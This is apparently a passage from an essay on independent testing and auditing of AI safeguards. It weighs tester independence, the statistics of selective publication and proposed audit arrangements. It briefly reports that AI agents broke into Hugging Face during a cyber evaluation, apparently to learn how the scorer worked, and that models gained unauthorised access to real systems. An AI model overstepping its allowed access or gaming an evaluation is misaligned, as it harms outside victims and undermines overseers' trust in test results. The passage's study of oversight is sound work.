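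But by the fifth version, the filter partly reflects the tester's own advice. If UK AISI then says that the safeguards have become much stronger, it is also saying that its collaboration succeeded. The statement may still be true, but the institute has a stake in the result, even though no money changed hands. Brundage and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen as an example of this problem, because its consulting left it auditing work it had helped design.

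Ordinary security testing is a better comparison than Enron. Companies often hire penetration testers to attack their networks, fix what the testers find, and invite them to try again. Brundage and colleagues use this example to show that a tester can think like an attacker while working closely with the company. Red-teamers also build their reputations by breaking systems, which should discourage them from going easy on one. UK AISI jailbroke every system it tested, so its record shows no sign that close relationships with developers made it lenient.

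Working closely with the developer probably did little harm to the search for flaws, and may have helped a great deal. It does more harm when the same people then have to judge whether the repaired system is good enough and decide how to describe it in public. This suggests dividing the work between two teams. One could help the developer for as long as both find it useful, and the other could attack the final version, with the number of queries and hours set in advance and a promise to publish the result either way.

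The two institutes could have done this for each other. For example, CAISI could have retested the repairs OpenAI made to its biological safeguards after UK AISI's reports, and UK AISI could have rerun CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent. The institutes work closely together, so these checks wouldn't have been fully independent, but they would still have been much better than having each company vouch for its own repairs.

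### How selective publication weakens good news

A favourable account is weaker evidence that safeguards improved if it would have appeared even without an improvement. In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts out thinking a company's safeguards are as likely to have improved during testing as not. A favourable account appears 90% of the time if they improved. An independent tester who always publishes also gives one by mistake 10% of the time when they didn't.

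A favourable account is then nine times as likely if the safeguards improved as if they did not. A reader who started at even odds should move to nine to one, or 90% confidence that the safeguards improved.

Now suppose the company chooses what to publish, and a favourable account appears 90% of the time when there has been an improvement and 45% of the time when there hasn't. A reader who started at even odds should then be only 67% confident of an improvement, even if the account is worded exactly as it would be had the company not chosen what to publish.

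Selective publication can mislead even when every published result is accurate. If testers produce six statistically independent results, and each has a 10% chance of looking good without any real improvement, a company that publishes its best result will have at least one good-looking result to report about 47% of the time.

The lack of a published account should count against the company, but it rarely does. In the second example, a reader who knows that a test took place and sees no favourable account should lower their estimate of the chance that the safeguards improved to about 15%, but a reader who doesn't know about the test has no reason to change theirs. An institute could correct this by announcing each test when it begins, even if the results had to wait. UK AISI is unlikely to do so because it keeps tests under code names.

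Several accounts can make up for the weakness of one, but only if they are independent. Three selective accounts would multiply the odds by eight, almost as much as a single account from the strict tester. A government notice that links to a company's post isn't an independent account, and neither is an article based on a system card.

Selection hardly matters for the failures that the companies admitted, but it does matter for claims that a repair worked. A company would usually believe that its repair had worked, and say so, even if the repair had stopped only the example the company had seen and not the whole class of attack. Such a claim is therefore very weak evidence until someone else has tried to break the repair.

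### Arrangements that answer more of the questions

The institutes had already used a better arrangement for publication before 2025. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives an overview of joint tests by the American and British institutes and refers readers to a more detailed technical report. OpenAI may have had rights of review, but readers could still see what the testers were willing to publish under their own names.

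OpenAI tried another approach in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released to the public. It trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI says it recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. The developer still wrote the account, but readers could at least see where the assessors had disagreed with it. The September posts could have included a similar list with little extra work.

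METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks came closer to verification in the strict sense. Anthropic first stated its claims about the risk, and METR then examined them. This made clear what the outside reviewer was checking, which the 2025 safeguard tests left vague. Brundage and colleagues consider the review one of the first audits at level 1.

Groups outside the developer also reported on the 2026 Hugging Face incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, published separate reports. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and gave its own view of their motive, which was apparently to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

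METR's separate report is better than a developer's sentence about what "UK AISI's view is", because METR could explain its evidence and doubts. Hugging Face had also disclosed the break-in before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet. A safeguard test usually has no outside victim who can disclose it first. Separate reports still don't settle every question. Investigators needed OpenAI's records, and METR had needed OpenAI's approval to publish its earlier evaluations of the company's models.

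In August 2026, Anthropic said it would work with METR on an independent review of incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. As with the Hugging Face investigation, the review would check events that the public already knew about.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators should have much better access than visiting ones, and would be harder to surprise with last-minute product changes. They may also become even closer to the staff whose work they check. The pledges would be most valuable if evaluators could publish without the company's approval and the company could not remove them for an unwelcome conclusion.

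Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so developers covered by the law won't be able to avoid scrutiny by going back on a voluntary pledge or declining to invite auditors. The audits could still be weak if the developer picks and pays an auditor who wants to be rehired the following year. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want alternatives to direct payment before AI auditing grows much more.

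Federal testing might avoid that difficulty. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that this work should strengthen CAISI. A legal right to test models would free CAISI from relying on invitations, but Congress would have to separately require it to publish its findings.
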